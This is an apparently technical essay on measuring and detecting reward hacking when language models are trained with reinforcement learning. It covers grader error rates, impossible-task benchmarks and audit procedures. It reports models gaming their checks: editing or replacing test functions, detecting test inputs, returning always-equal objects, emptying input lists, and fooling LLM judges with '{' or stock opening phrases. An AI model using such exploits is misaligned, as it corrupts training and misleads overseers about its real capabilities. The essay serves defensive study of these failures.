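The other three solutions were all for one problem whose answer key is wrong. The key gives an average loss of $3 per horse race, but the correct figure is $3.50. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes answered $3 and received credit. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 tries, so the benchmark recorded the problem as unsolved. If this problem were in a training set, RL would reward the arithmetic mistake.

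### Pass@k with valid reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automated this check. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both its final answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. The formula is the same as for ordinary pass@k, but fewer samples count as successes. Suppose eight of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only one of those eight has valid reasoning. At k = 128, the ordinary estimate is 0.66 and the stricter one is 0.125. At k = 1,024, both are 1, because a single valid solution is enough.

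The paper compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RL. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, judged each solution three times, checking for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps. The "any" rule accepts a solution if at least one of the three judgments approves it, the "majority" rule requires at least two, and the "all" rule requires all three. The "any" and "all" results give the upper and lower ends of a range for the stricter score.

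When the grader checked only the answers, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found earlier. When the grader also required valid reasoning, the base model's pass@k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 fell enough that the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was published after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

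The stricter measure changed the comparison less on the other three benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model produced valid solutions within a few tries, so its curve still approached that of the RL-trained model. On Minerva, RL did not improve performance even when the reasoning had to be valid. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while the RL training used math problems with whole-number answers.

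Two examples show how a base model can reach a correct answer without sound reasoning. One AIME problem asks how many rectangles fit inside a regular 12-sided polygon if each side of a rectangle lies along a side or diagonal of the polygon. The model considers only some of the diagonals, counts pairs of lines that need not form rectangles, gets 630 and halves it to reach the correct answer, 315. In a problem about a tetrahedron, the model writes down a wrong volume formula, skips the remaining calculation and states the correct answer, 104. It may have guessed, or it may have remembered the answer, since the problem predates the model's release.

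### Can both mathematics results be right?

The two results can both hold because the studies measured different things on different problems. Yue and colleagues checked whether each problem had at least one valid solution among all its samples. CoT-Pass@k also depends on how many valid solutions there are, so a base model can have a valid solution for most problems and still score badly at k = 128. The hand check also used GSM8K, which is much easier than AIME, and a filtered version of AIME 2024. Wen and colleagues kept the problems that were easy to guess, where a base model's score can fall most when its reasoning has to be valid.

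These differences do not explain everything. At k = 1,024, the AIME gap in the later study suggests that the base model had few or no valid solutions to some problems that the RL-trained model could solve. In the hand check, by contrast, the base model had valid solutions to five of six hard AIME problems and the RL-trained model to four. But the two studies used different models, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of solved problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 19. The order would reverse if five of the base model's successes were invalid and all 19 of the RL-trained model's were valid.

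An unreliable judge could also produce part of the gap. Suppose a base model has only two valid solutions to a problem and the judge wrongly rejects a valid solution in 20% of readings. If the judge's errors are independent, the "all" rule rejects each solution with probability 0.49 and both with probability 0.24. An RL-trained model with 300 valid solutions would almost certainly keep some of them, so the same judge lowers the base model's score much more. The judge might also be harsher on the base model's solutions if they are shorter and skip steps, since its instructions list missing steps as an error.

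Wrong approvals, by contrast, raise pass@k, and at large k a single one is enough to credit the model with solving a problem. Suppose that a base model has 20 flawed solutions with the right answer and no valid ones, and the judge wrongly approves a flawed solution in 10% of readings. If the three readings are independent, the chance that at least one flawed solution counts as valid is 99.8% under the "any" rule, 43% under the majority rule and 2% under the "all" rule. But the judge may repeat its mistake when it rereads the same text. If all three readings always agreed, the chance would be 88% under every rule.

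Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand on difficult cases, mostly ones where the base model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. These checks are good evidence that the judge finds real errors, but they do not measure how often it rejects valid solutions. Wen and colleagues also report that at least one of the three rules was right in every difficult case they studied. This rules out only cases where all three readings made the same mistake, because whenever the readings disagree, the "any" rule accepts and the "all" rule rejects, so one of them must be right.

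Evidence from other work is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, an earlier RL project whose trained model stayed ahead of the base model at up to 1,024 tries. The lead was especially persistent on recent programming problems, and the project's developers concluded that the base model was probably guessing elsewhere. In Shan Yang's comparison, resampling or reading the answers ruled out nearly all the physics problems that had seemed newly solved after RL. Closer checking can therefore remove apparent gains from RL as well as apparent successes by the base model. Ordinary pass@k probably overstates what a base model can properly solve on hard problems with short, guessable answers, but the size of the error is still uncertain.

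### Lucky guesses, weak tests and exploits

A lucky guess reaches the right answer through reasoning that does not justify it. A real attempt at the task can contain a mistake and still pass because the test is too weak to catch it. An exploit passes by taking advantage of how the grader works, as when a program replaces the tests meant to check it. All three raise pass@k when they are counted as successes, and all earn the same reward in RL. Training may still affect them differently because their success rates across prompts differ.

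Wen and colleagues give a simple argument for why RL should favour valid reasoning over luck. Let α be the chance that valid reasoning leads to an accepted answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and p the share of answers with valid reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for valid reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.02, these are about +2.6 and −0.28. A flawed solution that happens to be right still receives a positive score, but flawed solutions usually fail, so on average training discourages them.

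The argument depends on α exceeding β, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge may not always hold. A reliable exploit breaks this condition. If flawed answers were mainly an exploit that the grader accepts 95% of the time, β would be 0.95 and both signs would reverse, so training would favour the exploit over valid reasoning.

Training can also make a lucky answer more common on the same problem. For the polygon problem, 315 is correct even when the model reaches it through a faulty count, so repeated training on that problem could reinforce the faulty count. Wen and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated the DAPO training. After 180 steps, accuracy was close to 100% on most of the training problems that the base model had solved at least once in 64 tries, but a substantial share of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

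The share of correct answers with valid reasoning nevertheless rose steadily throughout the run. Ideal reweighting would have left this share unchanged on each prompt, so training seems to have favoured valid reasoning over luck. One likely reason is that a valid method, unlike a lucky mistake, helps on many problems. The judge could also account for part of the rise if it is more likely to approve the style of reasoning that RL produces.

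The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation without relying on a judge. Hacks became more common when the problems shared one wrong number, which resembles a general exploit, but not when each problem had its own wrong number, which resembles a lucky guess.

A bug that weak tests miss may be specific to one problem, such as dropping duplicates from a list of number words, or it may pass the tests on many. A habit of ignoring empty inputs, for example, would pass wherever the tests contain none. But a correct program earns the same reward, so training should do little to favor the bug if the model can write both. An exploit that works on many prompts can spread even if it starts out rarer than such bugs, as hard-coding did in the visible-test runs by Deng and colleagues.

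A fall in pass@k under stricter tests is a poor measure of the danger from exploits. The fall could be large because the base model makes many unrelated mistakes that training will not spread, or small even though a few of the rejected programs contain a trick that works on almost every prompt. Developers can get better evidence of what RL is likely to amplify by reading a sample of the rejected answers and checking whether the same trick appears on different problems.

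## How accurate must the second grader be, and how many samples are needed?

A reference grader keeps hacks out of the ceiling only if it rejects nearly all the wrong answers that the training grader accepts. The shared-error rate, ρ, is the share of those wrong answers that the reference grader accepts too. If a developer counts a sample as a success only when both graders accept it, correct answers add c to the success rate and hacks add ρh. The ceiling on a prompt is then

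1 − (1 − c − ρh)^k.

With ρ = 0 this is the true ceiling, and with ρ = 1 it is the ceiling under the training grader.

Suppose the starting model never solves a prompt (c = 0) but hacks it once in 100 tries (h = 0.01). The prompt's true ceiling is zero. Even a reference grader that accepts only one hack in 20 (ρ = 0.05) produces a false ceiling of 12% at k = 256. Cutting ρ to 0.02 lowers this to 5%. At k = 1,024, ρ = 0.05 gives a false ceiling of 40%, because 1,024 tries contain about ten hacks and the reference grader may accept any one of them.

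When kρh is far below 1, the false ceiling is roughly kρh. If k quadruples, the grader must therefore let through a quarter as many hacks to keep the false ceiling the same. The table gives the largest ρ that keeps the false ceiling on an unsolvable prompt at or below 5%.

| Hack rate h | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 8% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

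A mediocre reference grader is accurate enough at moderate k if the hack appears in one of every 1,000 answers. If the hack appears in one of every ten, hardly any grader is accurate enough, and the developer would do better to close the loophole before training.

A ceiling on the reward should count only the samples that both graders accept. A developer who relies on the reference grader alone also counts wrong answers that the training grader would have rejected, and those answers earn nothing in training. If the reference grader accepts just 0.5% of them, the false ceiling on the same prompt is about 72% at k = 256, even with ρ = 0.

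### Independent errors can still be too frequent

If the reference grader's mistakes are unrelated to the training grader's, ρ is the rate at which the reference grader accepts wrong answers. That rate can be high. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors, and in one of them a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on MATH-500. With ρ = 0.336, the false ceiling on the example prompt is 58% at k = 256, even though the two graders' mistakes are unrelated.

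Adding judges helps less than multiplying their error rates suggests. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of hacks. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of hacks, and requiring both to accept gives a false ceiling of 2.5%. If they make the same mistakes, both accept 10% and the false ceiling is 23%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes.

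The effect of shared errors also depends on how they are spread over prompts. The figures above assume that the reference grader is equally likely to accept every hack, but a fixed set of tests gives the same program the same verdict every time. Suppose that ρ averages 0.05 because the reference grader accepts every hack on one prompt in 20 and none on the others. The average false ceiling is then 4.6% at k = 256 and 5% at k = 1,024, instead of 12% and 40%. Concentrated errors inflate the average ceiling less, but on the affected prompts neither the ceiling nor regrading can detect the hack. If those prompts share a trick that also works on other prompts, training may make it common, and ρ then rises. A developer should therefore estimate ρ separately for each kind of hack where there is enough data.

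### Wrong rejections and false alarms

Like the faulty tests described earlier, a reference grader that rejects correct answers lowers the ceiling and can cause false alarms. If it rejects a share r of correct answers, c in the formula becomes (1 − r)c.

The next table shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Half of the prompts have c = 0.005 and no hacks, and the other half have h = 0.01 and no correct answers. The error rates come from Gupta and Joshi's results for the judge above and for AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers. These rates describe wrong answers in general, so using them for ρ assumes that hacks are no harder to spot than other mistakes.

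| Reference grader | Hacks accepted (ρ) | Correct answers rejected (r) | Average ceiling, k = 256 | Average ceiling, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.30 | 0.57 |

At k = 256, a run could earn 0.36 honestly and another 0.25 by hacking without exceeding the judge's ceiling. With AceMath-7B-RM, an entirely honest run that reached 0.36 would set off a false alarm. This grader's ceiling goes from six points too low at k = 256 to seven points too high at k = 1,024, because more samples give the model more chances to write both correct answers that the grader recognises and hacks that it misses. Near some intermediate k the two errors cancel, so the average looks right even though the ceilings on both halves are wrong.

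Wrong rejections are often most common on hard prompts, where the ceiling is most useful. One verifier in the survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. On easy prompts, wrong rejections would hardly matter. With c = 0.05, a grader that rejects 60% of correct answers still gives a ceiling of 0.99 at k = 256.

The grader can be much less accurate when it regrades the trained model's answers, because its errors are not multiplied by k. In the earlier example, a reward of 0.90 consisted of 0.75 from hacks and 0.15 from correct answers. The judge with ρ = 0.336 and r = 0.162 would accept answers contributing 0.38 to that reward, and so estimate the hack rate at 0.52 instead of 0.75. That estimate is too low, but still high enough to notice. A grader may therefore be good enough to monitor a training run even if it makes too many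 errors to set a ceiling.

### Auditing accepted answers

Estimating ρ requires checking which accepted answers are wrong without relying on either grader. The audit needs a random sample of the answers on which the graders disagree and another of the answers both accept, because shared errors occur only in the second group.

Suppose the training grader accepts 10,000 of the starting model's answers, and the reference grader accepts 9,000 of these and rejects 1,000. A reader checks 200 from each group and finds 100 wrong answers among the rejected ones and two among the accepted ones. At these rates, the reference grader has caught 500 wrong answers and missed 90, so ρ is 90/590, or about 15%. It has also rejected 500 of about 9,410 correct answers, so r is about 5%.

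The estimate of ρ is very uncertain because it depends on two errors in 200. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, which corresponds to a ρ between about 2% and 39%. Concentrating the audit on prompts that the starting model rarely solves helps, because a larger share of the accepted answers there is wrong. Even there, showing with 95% confidence that ρ is below 2% takes 149 confirmed hacks, all rejected by the reference grader. At one hack per 100 answers, that means sampling about 15,000 answers. Showing that ρ is below 0.5% takes 598 confirmed hacks.

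The stricter grader can be wrong, so a developer still has to read the answers it rejects. In one model family, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* audited all 2,821 rewarded answers that passed a task's original tests but failed a larger set of extra tests. The audit confirmed only 47.57% of them as wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. In two other model families, the share was 45.37% and 62.78%. Treating every failure on the extra tests as a hack could therefore overstate h by a factor of about two. The comparison still helped identify which tasks to check, because a score based on 16 samples per task from the starting model predicted which tasks would later reward answers that fail the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

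*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a careful audit of a grader. Two people judged 200 cases, half expected to be valid and half invalid, without seeing the labels, and agreed on 96%. Compared with their judgments after they settled their differences, the grader wrongly accepted two cases and wrongly rejected two, a rate of 2% each. With about 100 invalid cases, the true rate of wrong acceptance could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. These were also prepared cases, and a model under training may find answers that are harder to judge.

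For short answers, a program can build test cases whose correct verdict is certain. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) starts from known correct answers and rewrites them. A checker errs if it rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as 0.5 for 1/2, or accepts one that changes it. This produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers without human labels. The method tests how a checker handles notation, but it can't show how often a model will use that notation, and it doesn't generate hacks nobody has thought of.

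In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how many correct answers a rule-based checker rejects during training. They have a small language model recheck a random share of the rejections, then scale up the number it overturns. If the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the language model overturns 12 of 60 rechecked rejections, then about 120 of the rejected answers were correct. Provided that the checker's acceptances and the language model's verdicts are right, there were about 520 correct answers, and the checker rejected 23% of them. This rate, r, differs from the share of rejected answers that are correct, which is 20% here. Cai, Wang and colleagues cite an analysis in which that share was over 38%, but this figure is little help in estimating r unless one also knows how many answers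 the checker accepted.

An audit done before training may not stay valid. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of wrong answers that one verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. Over such a run, ρ would rise from 0.32 to 0.83, and a developer who kept using the initial value would underestimate it.

### Measuring hacks on impossible tasks

When a task has no honest solution, every pass is a hack, so nobody has to judge it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by making the tests contradict the written specification. It starts from 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks based on real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces the expected output of a single test, for example from 4 to 5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds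 a copy with a different expected output, so the same call must return both 4 and 5.

The main prompt tells the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a flawed test. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution and an empty one against each altered set of tests and removed any set that either could pass. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for the LiveCodeBench problems and did not check those this way.

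GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that detected the test input, counted how many times the test had called it, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

More recent models also differ widely. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on the LiveCodeBench version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks (95% interval 16.3% to 28.2%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of the passes were on one-off versions of the tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%, about twice its average over both kinds of task.

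Such a benchmark can measure the same model before and after RL. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that gpt-oss-20b hacked 3% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks before training and 38% after training in other coding environments that rewarded hacks. The tasks are designed so that no honest solution can pass, so the whole increase is hacking.

The rate on impossible tasks may not equal h in the ceiling formula. Zhong and colleagues allow up to ten submissions with feedback on failed tests, so their rate applies to a whole run, not a single answer. The prompt's wording matters even more, and changing it moved GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems from 92% to 1%. To estimate h for a training run, a developer has to use that run's prompt, tools and number of attempts.

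Thaman raises another limitation, which is that impossible tasks show what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, not whether it prefers a shortcut when an honest solution is available. This matters less for the ceiling than for most purposes, because the ceiling is informative only on prompts the starting model almost never solves. But on an ordinary hard prompt the tests agree with the specification, so the model does not see the contradiction that prompts some of these hacks. Cheating rates on easier tasks also don't carry over directly to harder ones. On the SWE-bench tasks, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because a shortcut also requires some understanding of the code.

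The passes also provide confirmed hacks for measuring ρ. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to identify the cheating runs, and the models caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench and 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. As reference graders, these models would have a ρ of 0.11 to 0.14 on LiveCodeBench and 0.35 to 0.58 on SWE-bench. With h = 0.01 and k = 256, the false ceilings would be 25% to 30% on LiveCodeBench and 59% to 77% on SWE-bench.

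Ghosh's judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did better, catching all 55 cheats in the study and wrongly flagging 5 of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules that checked for signs such as edited tests or copied test values missed 28 of the 55, for a ρ of about 0.51. Although the judge missed none, the 95% upper limit on its ρ is still 5.3%, which would allow a false ceiling of 13% in the same example. All 55 cheats were plain special cases in the code, so the result may not hold for subtler hacks.

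### Hacks too rare to see

If n independent samples contain no hack, the 95% upper limit on the hack rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Wu and colleagues use this formula for correct answers and calculate a limit of about 0.00037 when none of 8,192 samples is correct. The same limit applies to hacks if something recognises them.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how the samples are spread across prompts. The GRPO run by Yue and colleagues drew about 230 answers to each of 2,000 problems, or 460,800 in total. If all 8,192 samples come from one prompt, a hack whose rate is at the limit would have an 8% chance of appearing on that prompt during such a run. But drawing that many samples for every prompt would take 16.4 million answers, about 36 times as many as the run drew. If the 8,192 samples are instead spread over all the prompts, about four each, the limit applies only to the average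 rate, and the run could contain 168 hacks.

To be 95% confident that a run would contain fewer than one hack on average, a developer needs about three times as many clean samples as the run will draw, or roughly 1.4 million here. Collecting that many is rarely practical. The result would also apply only to the starting model, because training updates on other answers may make the hack more common.

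Plain sampling also can't tell very rare events apart. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if an event's true rate is far below 1/n, its observed rate in n samples is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly solve this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each query in a small set is to produce an unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This lets them forecast it for up to a thousand times more queries. A developer could try the same approach to forecast how often the most hackable prompt in a large training set would produce a hack, but the forecasts apply to a fixed model, not one that RL is changing.

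### EleutherAI's estimates of rare exploits

When EleutherAI supplied the opening words of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, as described earlier, it corrected for their rarity by importance sampling. Each successful exploit counts with the weight

probability that the model writes those opening words ÷ probability that the source of the words writes them.

If the model would write an opening once in 10,000 times and the source writes it once in 100, an exploit that follows that opening gets a weight of 0.01. Attempts that don't exploit get a weight of zero. The average weight over all attempts estimates the model's unaided exploit rate.

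The method works well only if the openings are natural for the model and likely to lead to an exploit. To find such openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, without any reasoning. EleutherAI then had the copy reason before answering and used the first words of that reasoning as openings. With five-word openings, 4.1% of attempts led to an exploit at the earliest checkpoint, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The copy's openings were also far more probable under the original model.

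EleutherAI checked the estimates against exploit rates from ordinary sampling, mostly with 64 answers per problem. The underestimates described earlier persisted well into the fine-tuning. At checkpoint 25, the estimate was 0.03%, while the measured rate was 1.1%. The estimate came within an order of magnitude of the measured rate only at checkpoint 44, when the model already exploited 6.6% of the time. After that, the estimates were too high, and some exceeded 1, the maximum possible probability.

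The estimator is unbiased in theory, but its estimates are usually too low in practice because a sample almost never includes the rare openings with enormous weights that would raise the average. The openings also missed the early exploits that followed ordinary reasoning and looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and by checkpoint 44 this had fallen to 16.7% of 192. A monitor that looks only for a plan to cheat can therefore miss the hacks that training reinforces first, and a low estimate from this method is not evidence that a run is safe.

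The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a 10% rate. It measured success by the AUC, the chance that a type that emerged had a higher slope than one that did not. The AUC was 1.00 with openings from the fine-tuned copy, 0.82 with openings from an unrelated model, and 0.52 (close to guessing) with openings from Claude.

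EleutherAI acknowledges that the test was easy. It covered 16 cases, and eight of the ten in which no exploit emerged came from a control model that had never been trained on exploits. The slopes were therefore mostly used to distinguish a model learning to exploit from one learning something else. A developer has the harder task of predicting which hacks will emerge within a single RL run, including types with no examples to fine-tune the copy on.

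### A procedure for one prompt set

A developer can combine these measurements as follows.

1. Choose k to match the number of answers that training will draw per prompt, which was about 52 in the LeetCode runs described earlier.
2. Sample at least 2k answers to each prompt from the starting model, with the prompt wording, tools and length limit that training will use. Run both graders on every answer and keep the texts.
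3. Read a random sample of the answers that both graders accept, and another of those that only the training grader accepts. Estimate h, ρ and r with confidence intervals, and do so separately for prompts that the model rarely solves. Add impossible versions of some prompts if there are too few confirmed hacks.
4. Multiply k, h and the upper limit of ρ. If the result is above about 0.05, close the most common loophole or improve the reference grader before using the ceiling. Choosing a smaller k also reduces the leakage, but it increases the risk of false alarms.
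5. Use half of the answers to sort the prompts by difficulty and the other half to compute their ceilings, counting only answers that both graders accept. Using the same answers for both would make some ceilings too low. A prompt with c = 0.005 has a 28% chance of no correct answer in 256 tries, and would then join the unsolved group with a ceiling of zero when its true ceiling is 0.72.
6. Divide 3 by the number of answers sampled to get the highest average rate at which a hack could have gone unseen, and multiply this by the number of answers in the planned run. The result is the number of such hacks that training might encounter.
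7. During training, compare the reward in each difficulty group with that group's ceiling, and regrade a random sample of answers at regular intervals. Where the ceiling is close to 1, rely on regrading alone. If either comparison raises an alarm, read the answers before deciding whether the cause is a hack, a new ability or a wrong rejection.
8. Repeat the audit of step 3 on answers that the trained model produces, and replace the old value of ρ if the new hacks get past the reference grader more often.

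## Which second graders catch which hacks?

The shared-error rate ρ depends on the kind of hack as well as on the two graders. If the reference grader is a large set of hidden tests, ρ can be near zero for programs that store the visible answers and 1 for programs that switch off the testing code. A useful reference grader differs from the training grader in whatever respect the hack exploits.

### More tests of the same kind

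The simplest reference grader for code is a larger set of tests that the model never sees. A program that returns stored outputs for the visible tests usually fails the hidden ones, because it has no outputs stored for their inputs. Extra tests also catch some ordinary bugs, such as those HumanEval+ finds in programs that pass HumanEval's original tests.

The variety of the expected outputs can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose a program stores the visible answers and prints "no" for every other input. If "no" is the right output for a fraction a of possible inputs, the program passes t randomly chosen hidden tests with probability a^t. If "no" is right for half the inputs, six tests reduce this probability to 1.6%. If it is right for nine in ten, it takes 38 tests to get below 2%, the level of ρ required for the ceiling at k = 256 if one answer in 100 is a hack. Hidden inputs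 chosen for their varied outputs would make the probability as low with far fewer tests.

Adding tests doesn't help if the hack disables the program that runs them. In the LeetCode environment described earlier, a model's own run_tests() replaces the original function. Adding 1,000 hidden cases to the original function wouldn't catch the hack, because the environment never calls that function. Every hack of this kind still passes, so ρ stays at 1.

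### Tests that the model's code cannot reach

An isolated grader runs the model's program in a separate process, sends it an input and reads the output as plain text. It keeps the expected answer outside that process and does the comparison there. A replacement run_tests() has no effect, because the grader never calls it. A program that exits early with a success signal fails because it produces no output. In ImpossibleBench, some programs returned an object that compared as equal to anything, but it loses this property once the grader converts it to text. If the grader also starts a new process for each test, the program cannot simply count how often a test has called it.

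If an isolated grader runs only tests that the model has seen, a program that hard-codes their outputs still passes. A reference grader for code therefore needs tests that are both hidden and isolated.

EleutherAI wrote djinn, a collection of coding problems, for its RL experiments. The problems cover 26 kinds of exploit, from inserting a particular string as a comment to tricks that are hard for the best open-weight coding models. Each kind has its own vulnerable verifier (a program that checks solutions), and one secure verifier serves as the comparison for all of them.

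In one of the harder exploits, the vulnerable verifier computes the expected output from the same input it has just passed to the model's code. Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers. The model's function empties the list and returns 0. The verifier then adds up the emptied list, also gets 0 and accepts the program. Hidden tests don't catch this, because the function empties their lists too. A verifier that computes the expected outputs in advance, or gives the function a copy of the list, rejects the program on the first list with a non-zero sum.

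Another djinn exploit works because the verifier, though it runs as intended, checks too few cases. Adding tests fixes this, while isolation has no effect. A single secure verifier therefore needs both isolation and enough tests to block both kinds of exploit.

Honest programs with bugs also widen the gap between the rewards from the vulnerable and secure verifiers. Qwen3-4B had a high pass rate on the coverage exploit because its honest programs often failed on unusual inputs. For the ceiling, it doesn't matter whether a wrong program is a hack or an honest mistake, since neither should count as a success. To find out whether the model is cheating, a developer can run the same full set of tests twice, once in the original test program and once in isolation. A program that passes only in the original has probably interfered with the testing, while one that fails in both probably has a bug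 or stored answers.

### Altered versions of the same task

A model may have memorised the answer to a published problem without being able to solve it. Changing the numbers changes the right answer, so the memorised one no longer earns credit. When the task is to write a program, the altered version is often another test input, and the developer can run the programs already sampled on it. An altered mathematics problem needs new answers, so it can't be used to check the old ones. The developer can instead compare pass@k on the two versions.

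Suppose that a model solves a problem honestly once in 1,000 tries and recalls its answer once in 20. Its pass@256 on the original problem is almost 1. On an equally hard version with new numbers, where the recalled answer is wrong, its pass@256 is 0.23, which is the true ceiling. A newly published exam prevents recall in the same way for a whole problem set, which is why Wen and colleagues included AIME 2025.

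The altered version may not be as hard as the original. Awkward numbers can make the arithmetic longer, and a change can accidentally allow an easier solution. Averaging over several versions of each problem reduces this error but requires new samples for each version.

Altered tasks do not catch an exploit that works on every problem. A program can replace the test function whatever the task, and a judge that accepts "{" as an answer can still accept it when the numbers in the problem change. RL tends to spread these general exploits more readily than tricks tied to one problem, so altered tasks are better at correcting an inflated pass@k than at revealing the hacks most likely to become common.

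### Matching rules and language-model judges

For mathematics, the reference grader can be a different type from the training grader. A rule-based matcher extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one under fixed rules of equivalence, while a language-model grader judges whether the two answers match. *From Accuracy to Robustness*, by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, measures the errors of both types, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after checking 1,000 of them against those of human annotators.

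More than 99% of the answers that the matchers accepted were correct, but the matchers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, mostly because they were in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes instead of 3 hours. With c = 0.005 and k = 256, this rejection rate would lower the ceiling from 0.72 to 0.67. On Skywork-OR1, a harder collection of problems, the matchers accepted only 78% of correct answers, and one matcher accepted only 47% on a set of science questions. The share accepted also fell as the models writing the answers became stronger, so a developer who regrades with a matcher may increasingly undercount correct answers during training.

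A judge recognises more of the unusual correct answers but can accept text that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues submitted 13 types of adversarial text as answers to 471 problems. The table shows the share of answers that each of six judges accepted for four of these types. "Math" in a name means the model is specialised in mathematics, and the number before "B" is its size in billions of parameters.

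| Judge | Empty symbols such as "{" | Gibberish | Adversarial opening phrases | "Answer explanation" texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 20.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

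The later judge audit by Lyu and colleagues found similarly large differences between judges. Larger judges tended to accept fewer adversarial texts, but the specialised 72-billion-parameter model still accepted 12.0% of them on average, ten times as many as the general model of the same size. The small xVerify accepted almost none. It outputs a verdict directly, whereas most of the other judges write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that adversarial text can steer that reasoning. When they used xVerify-3B as part of the reward in an RL run, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades.

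A rule-based matcher catches nearly all hacks of this type, because "{" does not equal the known answer. In the run where a model learned to write "{", the training grader was a hybrid that applied such a matcher first and sent only the rejected answers to a judge, R1-Distill-Verifier. This hybrid recovers correct answers that the rules miss, but it also passes every "{" on to the judge. If the developers had logged the matcher's verdicts separately, they would have had a reference grader without adding another one, and the share of answers that the rules accepted would have fallen while the reward rose.

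Matching rules and judges that compare only final answers both accept lucky guesses and memorized answers. Catching those requires checking the reasoning, as CoT-Pass@K does, or altering the task.

### Do judges from different families make the same mistakes?

Developers often choose a reference judge from a different model family, hoping it has different weaknesses, but some weaknesses are common to many families. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies "master keys", short texts that contain no solution but get a judge to accept them. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports false acceptance rates as high as 80% to 90% for such texts, across judges that include GPT-4o, Claude 4, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. Cai, Wang and colleagues cite rates of 35% to 66.8% for GPT-4o when an answer begins with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

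GPT-4o exposed the "{" hack in Huang and colleagues' RL run, but the cited rates suggest that it could have missed many hacks built on that opening phrase. A reference grader may expose one hack that the training grader accepts but miss another.

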